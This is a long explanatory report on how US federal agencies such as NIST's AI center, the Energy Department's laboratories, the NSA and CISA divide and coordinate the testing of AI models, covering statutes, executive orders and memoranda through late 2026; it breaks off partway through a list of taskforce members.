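# How US federal agencies divide and coordinate the testing of AI

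## What federal AI testing is and what overlap means

Several US government agencies test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or run laboratories and computers that others can use to test them. The tests examine how well a system performs and whether it could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. No single law assigns this work. Some of it is based on statutes, some on presidential orders that a later president can cancel, and some on agreements with AI companies, which mostly take part voluntarily.

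A small center in the Commerce Department has the broadest remit of any federal AI tester. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compared the center's work with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI has no equivalent system; companies have largely policed themselves, and their disclosures to the government have been mostly voluntary.

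### Testbeds and evaluations

An AI testbed is a facility or computing environment for trying out and measuring AI systems under controlled conditions. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could help cause. One testbed can host many evaluations. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers act as adversaries and look for flaws.

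Legal definitions of a testbed differ on whether its testing must be transparent. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), since revoked, required a testbed to be equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill that did not become law, covered any platform, facility or environment for testing new technologies, and did not mention transparency. A secret facility therefore fits the bill's definition, but it fits the order's only if "transparent" means transparent to people with clearances.

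One current example is the AI Technology Evaluation, a testbed run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST (2026) published a road map for it in July 2026. Bennet (2026) describes the process in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. A data provider contributes a task and an original dataset that no other participant, including the developers, can see. Developers submit models, and NIST measures them all on the same data with the same metrics, then tells the data provider how the best ones did. The data are kept secret because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill being tested. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them tests for the weapons or hacking capabilities that concern the security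 agencies.

### What a test needs

A tester first needs access to the model. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation. The tester may also need a version without safeguards, because safeguards can block responses that would show what the model can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of coverage gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

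Testing also takes computing power, since an evaluation may run a large model thousands of times. A 2023 bill summary, the Office of Senator Luján's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, called the Department of Energy the only agency with the computing and data to build and test advanced AI. The summary presents the sponsor's case for the bill, and it groups building with testing. Building an advanced model takes far more computing than testing one, and a tester can sometimes use the developer's own servers.

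Testers need chemists, biologists, weapons specialists and hackers to judge a model's answers, because a computer scientist usually cannot tell whether its advice on a chemical reaction would work. Some of these experts need security clearances because the answers they judge involve secrets. For example, nobody can grade a model's account of a nuclear weapon's design without knowing the design. Clearances and secure computers make such tests possible, but they also reduce the number of people who can check the results.

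Finally, the testers need to agree on a measure. If two agencies each write their own questions and scoring rules, a score of 40% on one test and 70% on the other may reflect the same ability. The testers also need to agree in advance on what score would be cause for concern.

### The agencies

Four names recur in the argument over who should supply all this.

- NIST develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI. CAISSI belongs to it.
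- The National Laboratories are the Department of Energy's 17 research laboratories. They run some of the country's most powerful computers, and some of them do classified nuclear weapons work. The 2024 Senate bill put their scientific and technical staff at over 40,000, a count of everyone and not of AI testers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It belongs to the Defense Department, which now also goes by "Department of War", the name in recent orders.
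- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

People who complain that too many agencies test AI often use "overlap" and "duplication" as if they meant the same thing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, keeps them apart. In GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for auditors and policymakers, the terms have these meanings:

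- **Fragmentation:** more than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works on the same broad national need, and there is room to improve the service they provide.
- **Overlap:** agencies or programs have similar goals, pursue them in similar ways, or serve similar beneficiaries.
- **Duplication:** two or more agencies or programs do the same things, or deliver the same services, for the same beneficiaries.

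GAO treats fragmentation, overlap and duplication as points on a continuum, since the first two can be early signs of the third. None of them necessarily means that something is wrong. According to the guide, several agencies may properly work in one area, and an overlap may have been planned to fill a gap in an existing program.

A gap is a task that no agency is responsible for. It is not one of GAO's three terms, but the guide includes an example. GAO studied eight agencies that oversee the safety of consumer products and found it unclear whether the Coast Guard or the Consumer Product Safety Commission should regulate some recreational boating equipment, so some unsafe products might go unregulated. In the same study, unclear boundaries also produced a useful overlap. Two agencies regulated infant carriers that parents can also use in cars, and agencies reported that such shared oversight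 could make protection more complete.

In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a model, and the government wants to know whether it would help an amateur make a toxic chemical agent. CAISI, a National Laboratory and an office in the Department of Homeland Security all take up the question. Their work is fragmented if organizing it differently could serve the government better.

CAISI asks the model 500 written chemistry questions and scores its answers. The laboratory asks volunteers without chemistry training to plan a harmless reaction with the model's help, and experienced chemists grade the plans. The two tests overlap because they have similar goals, although their methods differ. If the model does well on the questions but the volunteers' plans fail, the government learns from the two results together that the model's ability to answer chemistry questions was not enough to help these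 volunteers plan a reaction.

If the Homeland Security office runs CAISSI's 500 questions again on the same model and sends the score to the same White House staff, it duplicates CAISSI's work. This wastes money unless somebody wanted a check on the first score. If the office instead writes for the operators of chemical plants, who never see CAISSI's results, the same activity has different beneficiaries, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about what to call it. This difficulty will recur with real AI tests, because one result may serve a developer, a general and a hospital's purchasing department.

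A month later, the company updates the model and connects it to a service that orders laboratory supplies. Each office assumes another is testing the new version, but none is. The government now has both duplicate testing and a testing gap on the same issue, and merging the two sets of 500 questions would not close the gap.

The number of programs counted depends on how a program is defined. GAO and a White House committee counted federal science and mathematics education programs a year apart. GAO found 209 programs in 13 agencies, and the committee found 252 in 11. A claim that there are too many AI testers likewise requires a definition of a tester.

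### The legal verbs

Orders and bills use a few stock phrases to divide work among agencies. The 33 definitions in Executive Order 14110 included neither "coordination" nor "consultation". This section therefore gives the phrases their ordinary meanings, which lawyers could dispute in borderline cases, especially for "coordination".

| Wording | Ordinary effect | Who holds the decision |
|---|---|---|
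| "shall" | Puts a duty on the named official | That official |
| "may" | Gives the official a power without a duty to use it | That official, including whether to act at all |
| "through" | Names the subordinate who carries out a department head's part | Formally the department head, in practice often the subordinate |
| "in coordination with" | Has the lead work with others so that their efforts fit together | Still the lead, though the others can expect a hand in the work |
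| "in consultation with" | Has the lead ask others for their views | The lead, who can hear the advice and reject it |

A drafter who wanted to give a second agency a veto would normally write "with the concurrence of".

Under title 15 of the U.S. Code, NIST "shall" advance standards and guidelines for AI. Under a subsection that Congress added in 2022, its director "may" establish AI testbeds, in coordination with other federal agencies "as appropriate". The subsection does not require NIST to run any testbeds, or any other agency to lend it computers or scientific staff.

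Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 uses nearly all of this vocabulary. It says that three leads "shall" develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War "through" the NSA director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security "through" the CISA director. They act "in consultation with" several White House officials and the Secretary of Commerce, "through" the director of NIST. They also act "in coordination with" other agencies "as appropriate", which lets the leads choose the agencies. The NSA director alone determines the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the Commerce Department is not among those the director is to consult on that decision. The order does not name the Department of Energy. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organizations should do technical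 work such as developing the benchmark.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order that Trump signed in June differed from a May draft in two notable ways. It cut the government's early access from as much as 90 days to 30, and it added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to be consulted, without giving Commerce a vote. Under the U.S. Senate bill of 2024, the Secretary of Energy would have run a program to evaluate AI risks and consulted officials including the NSA director and the Secretary of Commerce.

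None of these phrases is easy to enforce. Executive Order 14409 ends with a standard clause that it creates no right any party can enforce against the government in court. If the leads never consult NIST, its director can do little more than complain to the White House or Congress.

### Memoranda of understanding

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written agreement between agencies on who does what, which officials on each side can later cite. NIST and the Department of Energy could use one to settle which of them tests a model's chemistry abilities and which tests its hacking abilities, who receives the model from the developer, what results they exchange, and who resolves disagreements.

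A memorandum of understanding (MOU) between agencies depends largely on their leaders' willingness to follow it, because courts will not normally enforce it. It usually provides no funding. It cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld or release one from a duty that Congress has imposed. An agency that wants to pay another for computer time needs funds and separate legal authority, such as the Economy Act, which lets agencies buy services from each other.

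Congress can require agencies to sign a memorandum of understanding. The TEST AI Act would direct NIST to coordinate with the Department of Energy "through a memorandum of understanding" and set up testbeds, including classified ones where necessary, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Luján. If the bill became law, refusing to sign would be illegal, but the agencies could probably still sign a vague memorandum unless Congress also specified what it must contain. The bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee but stalled before a floor vote, and a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced it in May 2025, as CDO Magazine (2025) reported.

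### The dispute

The dispute over federal AI testing is mainly about who should lead it. Taylor (2026), who established the Commerce Department's center at NIST, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for public, standardized tests, which favors a civilian agency that publishes its methods. Others would build on the National Laboratories, which have the computers and the weapons scientists. Executive Order 14409 already assigns the decision on hacking ability to the NSA director, and supporters of that choice can argue that publishing a test of dangerous skills also gives people a guide to those skills.

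People also disagree about whether the government needs one tester or several. A single tester spares developers repeated requests and can hold them all to the same standard. Several testers can catch each other's mistakes and bring different expertise, but they require more staff and make it more likely that some task goes undone.

When several agencies test AI, a statute, an executive order, a memorandum of understanding or a common superior can coordinate their work. The White House has recently moved toward a common superior. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the president's science policy director and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC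 News reported that by November, critics feared officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

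## How the testing is divided among agencies

The White House's closer supervision of CAISSI is the latest in a series of changes since 2021, most of which presidents and department heads made without Congress. The general AI duties that Congress gave NIST and the Energy Department are still law. A memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 divided the testing by type of risk, assigning tests for nuclear risks to one agency and classified tests of hacking ability to another. President Trump has since changed the part on hacking, and the legal status of the rest is unclear.

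### The general duties in the 2020 Act

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as part of the annual defense bill, which became law on January 1, 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. Congress wanted research, standards and a trained workforce, and it did not tell any agency to test a company's model before release.

The U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2021) gives NIST four duties. NIST must advance shared frameworks, standards, guidelines and methods for AI. It must also support the development of a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems in use, technical standards for trustworthy systems, and standards for testing training data and applications for bias. NIST published the risk framework in January 2023 as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Testing is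 mentioned only in the duty on bias, where NIST must help write the standards. NIST could meet all four duties without testing a company's model or using its power to set up testbeds.

In 2022 Congress directed that NIST's director "shall continue to support" the development of AI and data science and carry out the activities of the 2020 Act. This instruction, now in the U.S. Code under the heading *Artificial intelligence*, does not assign any particular test, but it would make it hard for a director to treat NIST's AI work as temporary.

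The Energy Department's list of duties is longer and involves more money. Under the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Research Program*, the Secretary of Energy must run a research program to improve AI tools and make AI methods more reliable for the department's own mission. The Secretary must fund research on topics that include trustworthy AI, which covers "assurance, verification, validation, security, and control", and must make the National Laboratories' high-performance computers available for the program. Testing could easily be part of this work, but Congress ordered research, and a general-purpose chatbot does not obviously fall within the department's mission unless it could affect something like energy supply or nuclear security.

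The same section requires the Secretary of Energy to review the department's risk policies and, where necessary, issue ones consistent with the NIST framework, so Congress expected Energy to follow NIST on risk management. It also lets the Secretary accept money from other federal agencies for a project, or give money to them, within the limits of spending bills. Energy and NIST can therefore legally share the cost of a test if the test counts as part of the research program.

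Both sets of duties remain in force, but Congress authorized funding for them only through fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025. The U.S. Code lists $64 million for NIST in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, and $200 million for the Department of Energy, rising to $262.16 million over the same period. These sums are permission for later spending bills, and an agency receives nothing until such a bill passes. Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorizations expire, but the lapse gives anyone who wants to cut the work an easy argument.

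More recently, in July 2025, Congress appropriated $150 million for the Department of Energy to prepare its scientific data and start work on self-improving AI models for science and engineering. The money is available until the end of September 2026. The provision does not mention testing the models that companies sell.

### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

Tests for dangerous capabilities entered the division of work with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023, and which appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Four departments or agencies received tasks that bear on testing:

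- NIST had to write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to help make testbeds available, in coordination with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research.
- The Energy Department had 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds, and had to build them as far as its funds allowed. The tools had to cover at least nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security threats.
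- The Department of Homeland Security had to study how people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The Commerce Department had to make companies that were training the largest models report on them, including the results of their own red-teaming.

NIST and Energy were both to work on biological risks, so their tasks overlapped in GAO's sense. The overlap was probably deliberate. NIST was to produce methods that anyone could use, while Energy was to produce tools for its own specialists, who could work with classified information.

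Reporting was the compulsory part for companies. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense. Commerce proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, and placed it at NIST. When Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the tasks in the list above lost their legal force, but the institute survived because it depended on a decision by the Secretary of Commerce, not on the order. The Energy Department lost its instruction to build testbeds for weapons risks, but it could continue such work under its 2020 research program and its older responsibilities for nuclear security.

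### The national security memorandum of October 2024

President Biden set out the most detailed division of the work in National Security Memorandum 25, issued on October 24, 2024. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, it was to tell the developer through the institute.

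He then divided the tests by type of risk, and by whether they involved classified information.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | The same |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | No single lead. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to write a road map, and Energy was to set up a pilot project |
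| Models acting on their own | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

The Energy Department, whose National Nuclear Security Administration looks after the country's nuclear weapons, led both the classified and unclassified nuclear tests, largely because of the Atomic Energy Act. Under that law, information on the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person working at home, and the department controls access to it. A model's answer to a good test question could therefore be secret. A civilian tester at NIST who wrote such questions without the department's help would have trouble knowing which answers were right, and might break the law by storing the right ones.

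The NSA had 120 days to develop a capability for rapid classified testing of AI's hacking ability, in coordination with the institute, which remained responsible for unclassified testing. A developer could therefore expect two federal tests of the same ability, one using public techniques and one drawing on what the NSA knows about attacking and defending networks. Outsiders cannot see the classified test, so they cannot judge how much it duplicates the other.

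Chemical and biological testing is the weakest part of the design. Biden gave three agencies 210 days to agree on a road map for classified tests, in consultation with the Defense Department, but put none of them in charge. He may have had no obvious candidate. Energy's laboratories have biologists and secure facilities, and Homeland Security has its own biodefense work, but neither department has the kind of legal control over biological secrets that Energy has over nuclear ones.

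Biden also required any agency that ran or paid for AI safety tests to send the results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. But the institute had no authority over systems that national security agencies were considering for their own use. An agency that wanted to buy a model for its analysts remained responsible for evaluating it.

Nearly all of this was due after the presidential election, and most of it after Biden's term, when the officials who wrote the plan were no longer there to enforce it. The 120-day deadline was February 21, 2025, and the 210-day deadline was May 22. Some of the work began before Biden left office. The Commerce Department convened the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of evaluators, in November 2024, and signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy that year.

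Trump's order of January 20, 2025 revoked Executive Order 14110 but not the memorandum, a separate document. In the same order, he told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. A president can rescind such a memorandum without publishing a notice, so the lack of an announcement would be little evidence of whether this one was rescinded.

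### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. It told the White House advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). They were to work with other White House officials and any agency heads they thought relevant, so the Commerce and Energy departments were not guaranteed a role.

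In June 2025, before the plan appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center's duties changed less than this sharp change in tone might suggest.

CAISI remained industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden had included those three among the risks he assigned to the institute for unclassified testing. Neither list included nuclear risks. Unlike the memorandum, the new mission did not mention civil rights, discrimination or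 privacy. Lutnick also directed the center to evaluate foreign AI systems, in practice mainly Chinese ones, including for hidden backdoors, and to oppose foreign regulation that he considered burdensome for American companies.

Secretary Lutnick changed the center's name and mission under his own authority over the department, without a new law or executive order. A successor could change them again in the same way.

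### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan is a list of recommended policies, so it does not bind agencies as a statute or order would. It shows how the administration meant to divide the work at that time, and several of its recommendations deal with testing.

The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies that had expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. As written, this was a broader role than Biden had given the institute, because he had excluded nuclear risks from its tests. In practice, the Energy Department still had the nuclear secrets and the people with clearances. The plan also had CAISI lead the work on foreign models, together with the national security agencies. It recommended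 that Commerce, Energy, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies all recruit leading AI researchers.

NIST, including CAISI, would publish guidance so that other agencies could evaluate AI systems for their own missions. Testing would be spread across many agencies, and the guidance is meant to give them common methods. NIST, Energy and the National Science Foundation would jointly lead work on the science of measuring AI, and CAISI would hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare their experience.

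The Action Plan assigned testbeds to the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, but for a different purpose than Biden's order did. Biden wanted Energy to use its testbeds to find out whether a model could help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The plan's testbeds were for trying out new AI systems in realistic settings, such as farming, transport and health care, and helping bring them to market. A facility could do both, but a budget officer who funds such trials has no particular reason to fund tests for dangerous capabilities. The plan left those tests mostly to CAISI, the smallest of the bodies involved. According to ABC News, the center now receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

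### The order and memorandum of June 2026

CAISI's lead on hacking tests lasted less than a year. On June 2, 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the classified hacking tests and left Commerce a consulting role. The order added this classified process without formally ending CAISI's own tests, since the center's unclassified mission was still in place.

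A national security memorandum on AI appeared the same month. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that Trump wanted deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to protect advanced models, and the data centers that run them, from foreign adversaries. Neither instruction divides testing among agencies. It is unclear whether the June memorandum replaced the 2024 one, or what testing, if any, it requires.

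Whether Biden's memorandum is still in force matters least for the NSA, which has a newer instruction in Executive Order 14409, and for CAISI, whose mission comes from the Commerce Department. It matters more for the Energy Department, which the memorandum gave the lead on nuclear tests and the pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests. If the memorandum is no longer in force, the National Laboratories can still test models under their general powers, and nobody else can easily run the nuclear tests. But Energy could no longer cite the memorandum as its mandate for the pilot, and no agency would have to send its results to CAISI within 30 days.

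The 2024 memorandum seems to be the best record of how the agencies arranged the work, but it may no longer bind any of them.

### The changes of autumn 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (number 14434, according to Mills (2026), *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, while earlier regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. None of the provisions in that account adds or removes an agency's testing duties.

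For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal definition as AI, the one in title 15 of the U.S. Code. Only Congress can change that definition, but the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new one to Congress along with changes to other laws. Mills reports that the proposal must also address whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the old one. The duties of NIST and Energy under the 2020 Act depend on what counts as AI, so if Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable systems, it could narrow those duties without amending the sections that contain them.

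The heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on the same day. As Mills describes it, they promised internal controls on their most advanced models, independent outside assessments of those controls, and supervision by their boards. The assessors would check how a company manages its models rather than measure what the models can do. The accord has no legal enforcement mechanism, and ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

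The following Sunday, October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. According to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three co-leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

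None of the four leaders comes from Commerce or Energy, the departments with the broadest civilian testing work, though Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. There is little basis so far for reading a shift of power into this list. Trump had not said what powers the Force would have when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). He did say that it would consult widely, including with consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). For now the Force looks like a coordinating committee without tests, laboratories or a known budget of its own.

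The Commerce Department's center took its third name, CAISSI. In October, Reuters still described its work as evaluating advanced models for safety and capabilities, so its mission does not seem to have changed with the name.

The center's supervision has changed more than its mission. According to the report Reuters cited, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would be around April. The plan for three of the center's officials to report to the two men was in addition to that invitation. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is still formally part of Commerce, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. The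 head of NIST, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross therefore all have some claim to direct its very small staff, while Clayton coordinates federal AI policy as a whole.

### Who does what in December 2026

Statutes protect little of this arrangement. A president cannot cancel the general duties of NIST and Energy under the 2020 Act, or the Atomic Energy Act's rules on nuclear secrets. But the duties in the 2020 Act are so general that NIST could stop testing advanced models and still comply. Trump could withdraw the NSA's role in judging hacking ability by signing another order, as he did with Biden's assignments in January 2025. The Commerce Secretary can reorganize the Commerce center without a presidential signature. Congress could still resist such changes by attaching conditions to these bodies' funding.

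The table gives the position as of early December 2026. "Unclear" refers to the uncertain status of the 2024 memorandum.

| Agency | What it tests | Legal basis | Classified or open | Who can undo the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Commercial models, for hacking, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Decisions of the Commerce Secretary, under NIST's general statutory powers; voluntary agreements with developers | Unclassified, but the center has stopped publishing its reports | The Commerce Secretary or the president |
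| The rest of NIST | How well models perform particular tasks; methods and standards for other testers | Statute: 2020 Act and later additions | Open methods, with secret test data where needed | Congress for the general duties; NIST's director for a particular testbed |
| Energy Department and its National Laboratories | Reliability of AI for science and energy | Statute: 2020 Act | Mostly open | Congress |
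| Energy Department, mainly the National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear and radiological risks | 2024 memorandum (unclear); the Atomic Energy Act governs the secrets | Both | The president for the assignment; Congress for control of the secrets |
| Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce together | Chemical and biological risks that require secret information | 2024 memorandum (unclear) | Classified | The president |
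| NSA | Hacking ability, including which models pass the threshold | Executive Order 14409 | Classified | The president |
| Treasury and CISA | Joint leads with the NSA in designing the hacking tests | Executive Order 14409 | Classified | The president |
| Agencies that buy AI | Systems for their own use | Each agency's own statutes and purchasing rules | Depends on the use | Congress or the president, depending on the rule |
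| Super Intelligence Force | No tests of its own announced; coordinates federal policy | Presidential decision | Not applicable | The president |

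## The case for a civilian lead agency at NIST

People who want a civilian agency to lead federal AI testing usually mean the Commerce Department's center at NIST. Under this plan, a developer would bring a new model to the center, and the security agencies and National Laboratories would join the tests there instead of each approaching the developer separately.

Commerce secretaries of both parties have backed the arrangement. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in NIST's November 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, that the institute would lead by "centralizing the top-notch national security and AI expertise" in government. Howard Lutnick criticized the institute but kept it as the point of contact for developers. The institute's main supporter in Congress is Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who wants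 to make its work on evaluations and standards permanent, according to MeriTalk.

### Why the tester should be civilian

The most practical argument for a lead agency is that it would save developers time. A developer a few weeks from releasing a model has to arrange secure access for the testers, explain how the model works and discuss the results. If four agencies ask separately, the developer does all this four times, and the agencies may test different versions. Executive Order 14409 has already weakened this argument by setting up a classified process, under other lead agencies, for testing models' hacking ability. Supporters of the center can reply that this split is the problem they want to fix.

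Measurement is NIST's specialty. In NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Chris Fall, then the center's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding advanced AI. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 hacking tasks and its successor solves 23. The score has risen from 40% to 46%, but if the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large. A tester could not conclude from this result that the new model is more dangerous. Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets and what tools it can use, so agencies have to agree on these conditions before they can compare results. NIST would still need experts in other fields, such as virologists to judge questions about viruses.

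NIST also has no power to fine a company or ban its product, and it does not collect intelligence. A developer therefore risks less by showing NIST a model with serious flaws. The NSA has different interests because it breaks into foreign networks and can use the software flaws that a model finds.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, is more worried about political leverage. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, was responding to a New York Times report that the White House might give the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director first access to new models. Loesel argues that a government that can delay a company's revenue will ask for more over time. It might first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China as a precedent. China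 began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, added security assessments for public AI services in 2023, and gradually turned registration into licensing. Loesel would rather keep voluntary testing at the center, and cites a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release.

This argument is mainly against compulsion, so it counts against the NSA only if the NSA's review is compulsory. The order Trump signed in June disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so on paper the NSA's process is as voluntary as the center's. A civilian lead would not remove the leverage either. NIST may not be a regulator, but its parent, the Commerce Department, runs the main US system of export controls on commercial technology. De Mooy (2026) reports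 in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026.

The remaining argument is that a civilian center can publish its methods and results. Hospitals, banks and state governments buy AI systems, and few of their staff have security clearances. If the method is published, they can repeat a test, and outside researchers can find mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The center would not have to publish everything. De Mooy points out that US export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. But the center has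 stopped issuing public reports, so for now it offers outsiders little more than a classified tester would.

Developers have supported the center mainly by letting it test their models. According to Loesel, Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available to it before release since 2024. They evidently find the arrangement tolerable, but it is harder to tell whether they prefer it to the alternatives, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reasons to cooperate with whichever agency asks.

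### From agreement to feedback

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This brought the number of companies known to work with it to at least five, including OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's earlier partnerships had continued under a new president, but it had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

Testing under these agreements works roughly as follows:

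1. The developer signs a voluntary agreement that covers tests before release, tests after release and joint research.
2. It gives the center access to a model. Developers frequently supply a version with reduced safeguards or none.
3. The center's staff test the model for capabilities that matter to national security. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments.
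4. The evaluators from other agencies give their feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the center convenes.
5. The center shares information with the developer, which decides whether to change the product. Officials also learn what the model can do and how American models compare with foreign ones.

The provision for classified environments supports the case for a civilian lead, because it allows a civilian agency to be in charge of classified tests. The center can hold the agreement with the developer while people with clearances run the test in a secure facility. The center still needs another agency to lend the people and often the facility.

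The process as NIST describes it does not allow the center to delay a release. If its testers concluded that a model would help an amateur make a nerve agent, and the company disagreed, the testers could warn other officials, but someone else would have to act. Supporters accept this limit in exchange for voluntary access, but it would be a major drawback if a company ever ignored a serious warning.

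By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. This is good evidence that companies will give a civilian tester their models before release, which the plan depends on. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the work. NIST did not break the total down by developer or type of risk, or say how many tests took place before release. An afternoon of automated questions and a month of red-teaming could each count as one evaluation. NIST also gave no example of a product that a company had changed because of a test.

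### The TRAINS Taskforce

The center is too small to employ experts in every field it tests, so it borrows them. Its main means of doing so is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute announced on November 20, 2024 and chaired from the start. The other founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI;
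- the Energy Department and ten of its National Laboratories;
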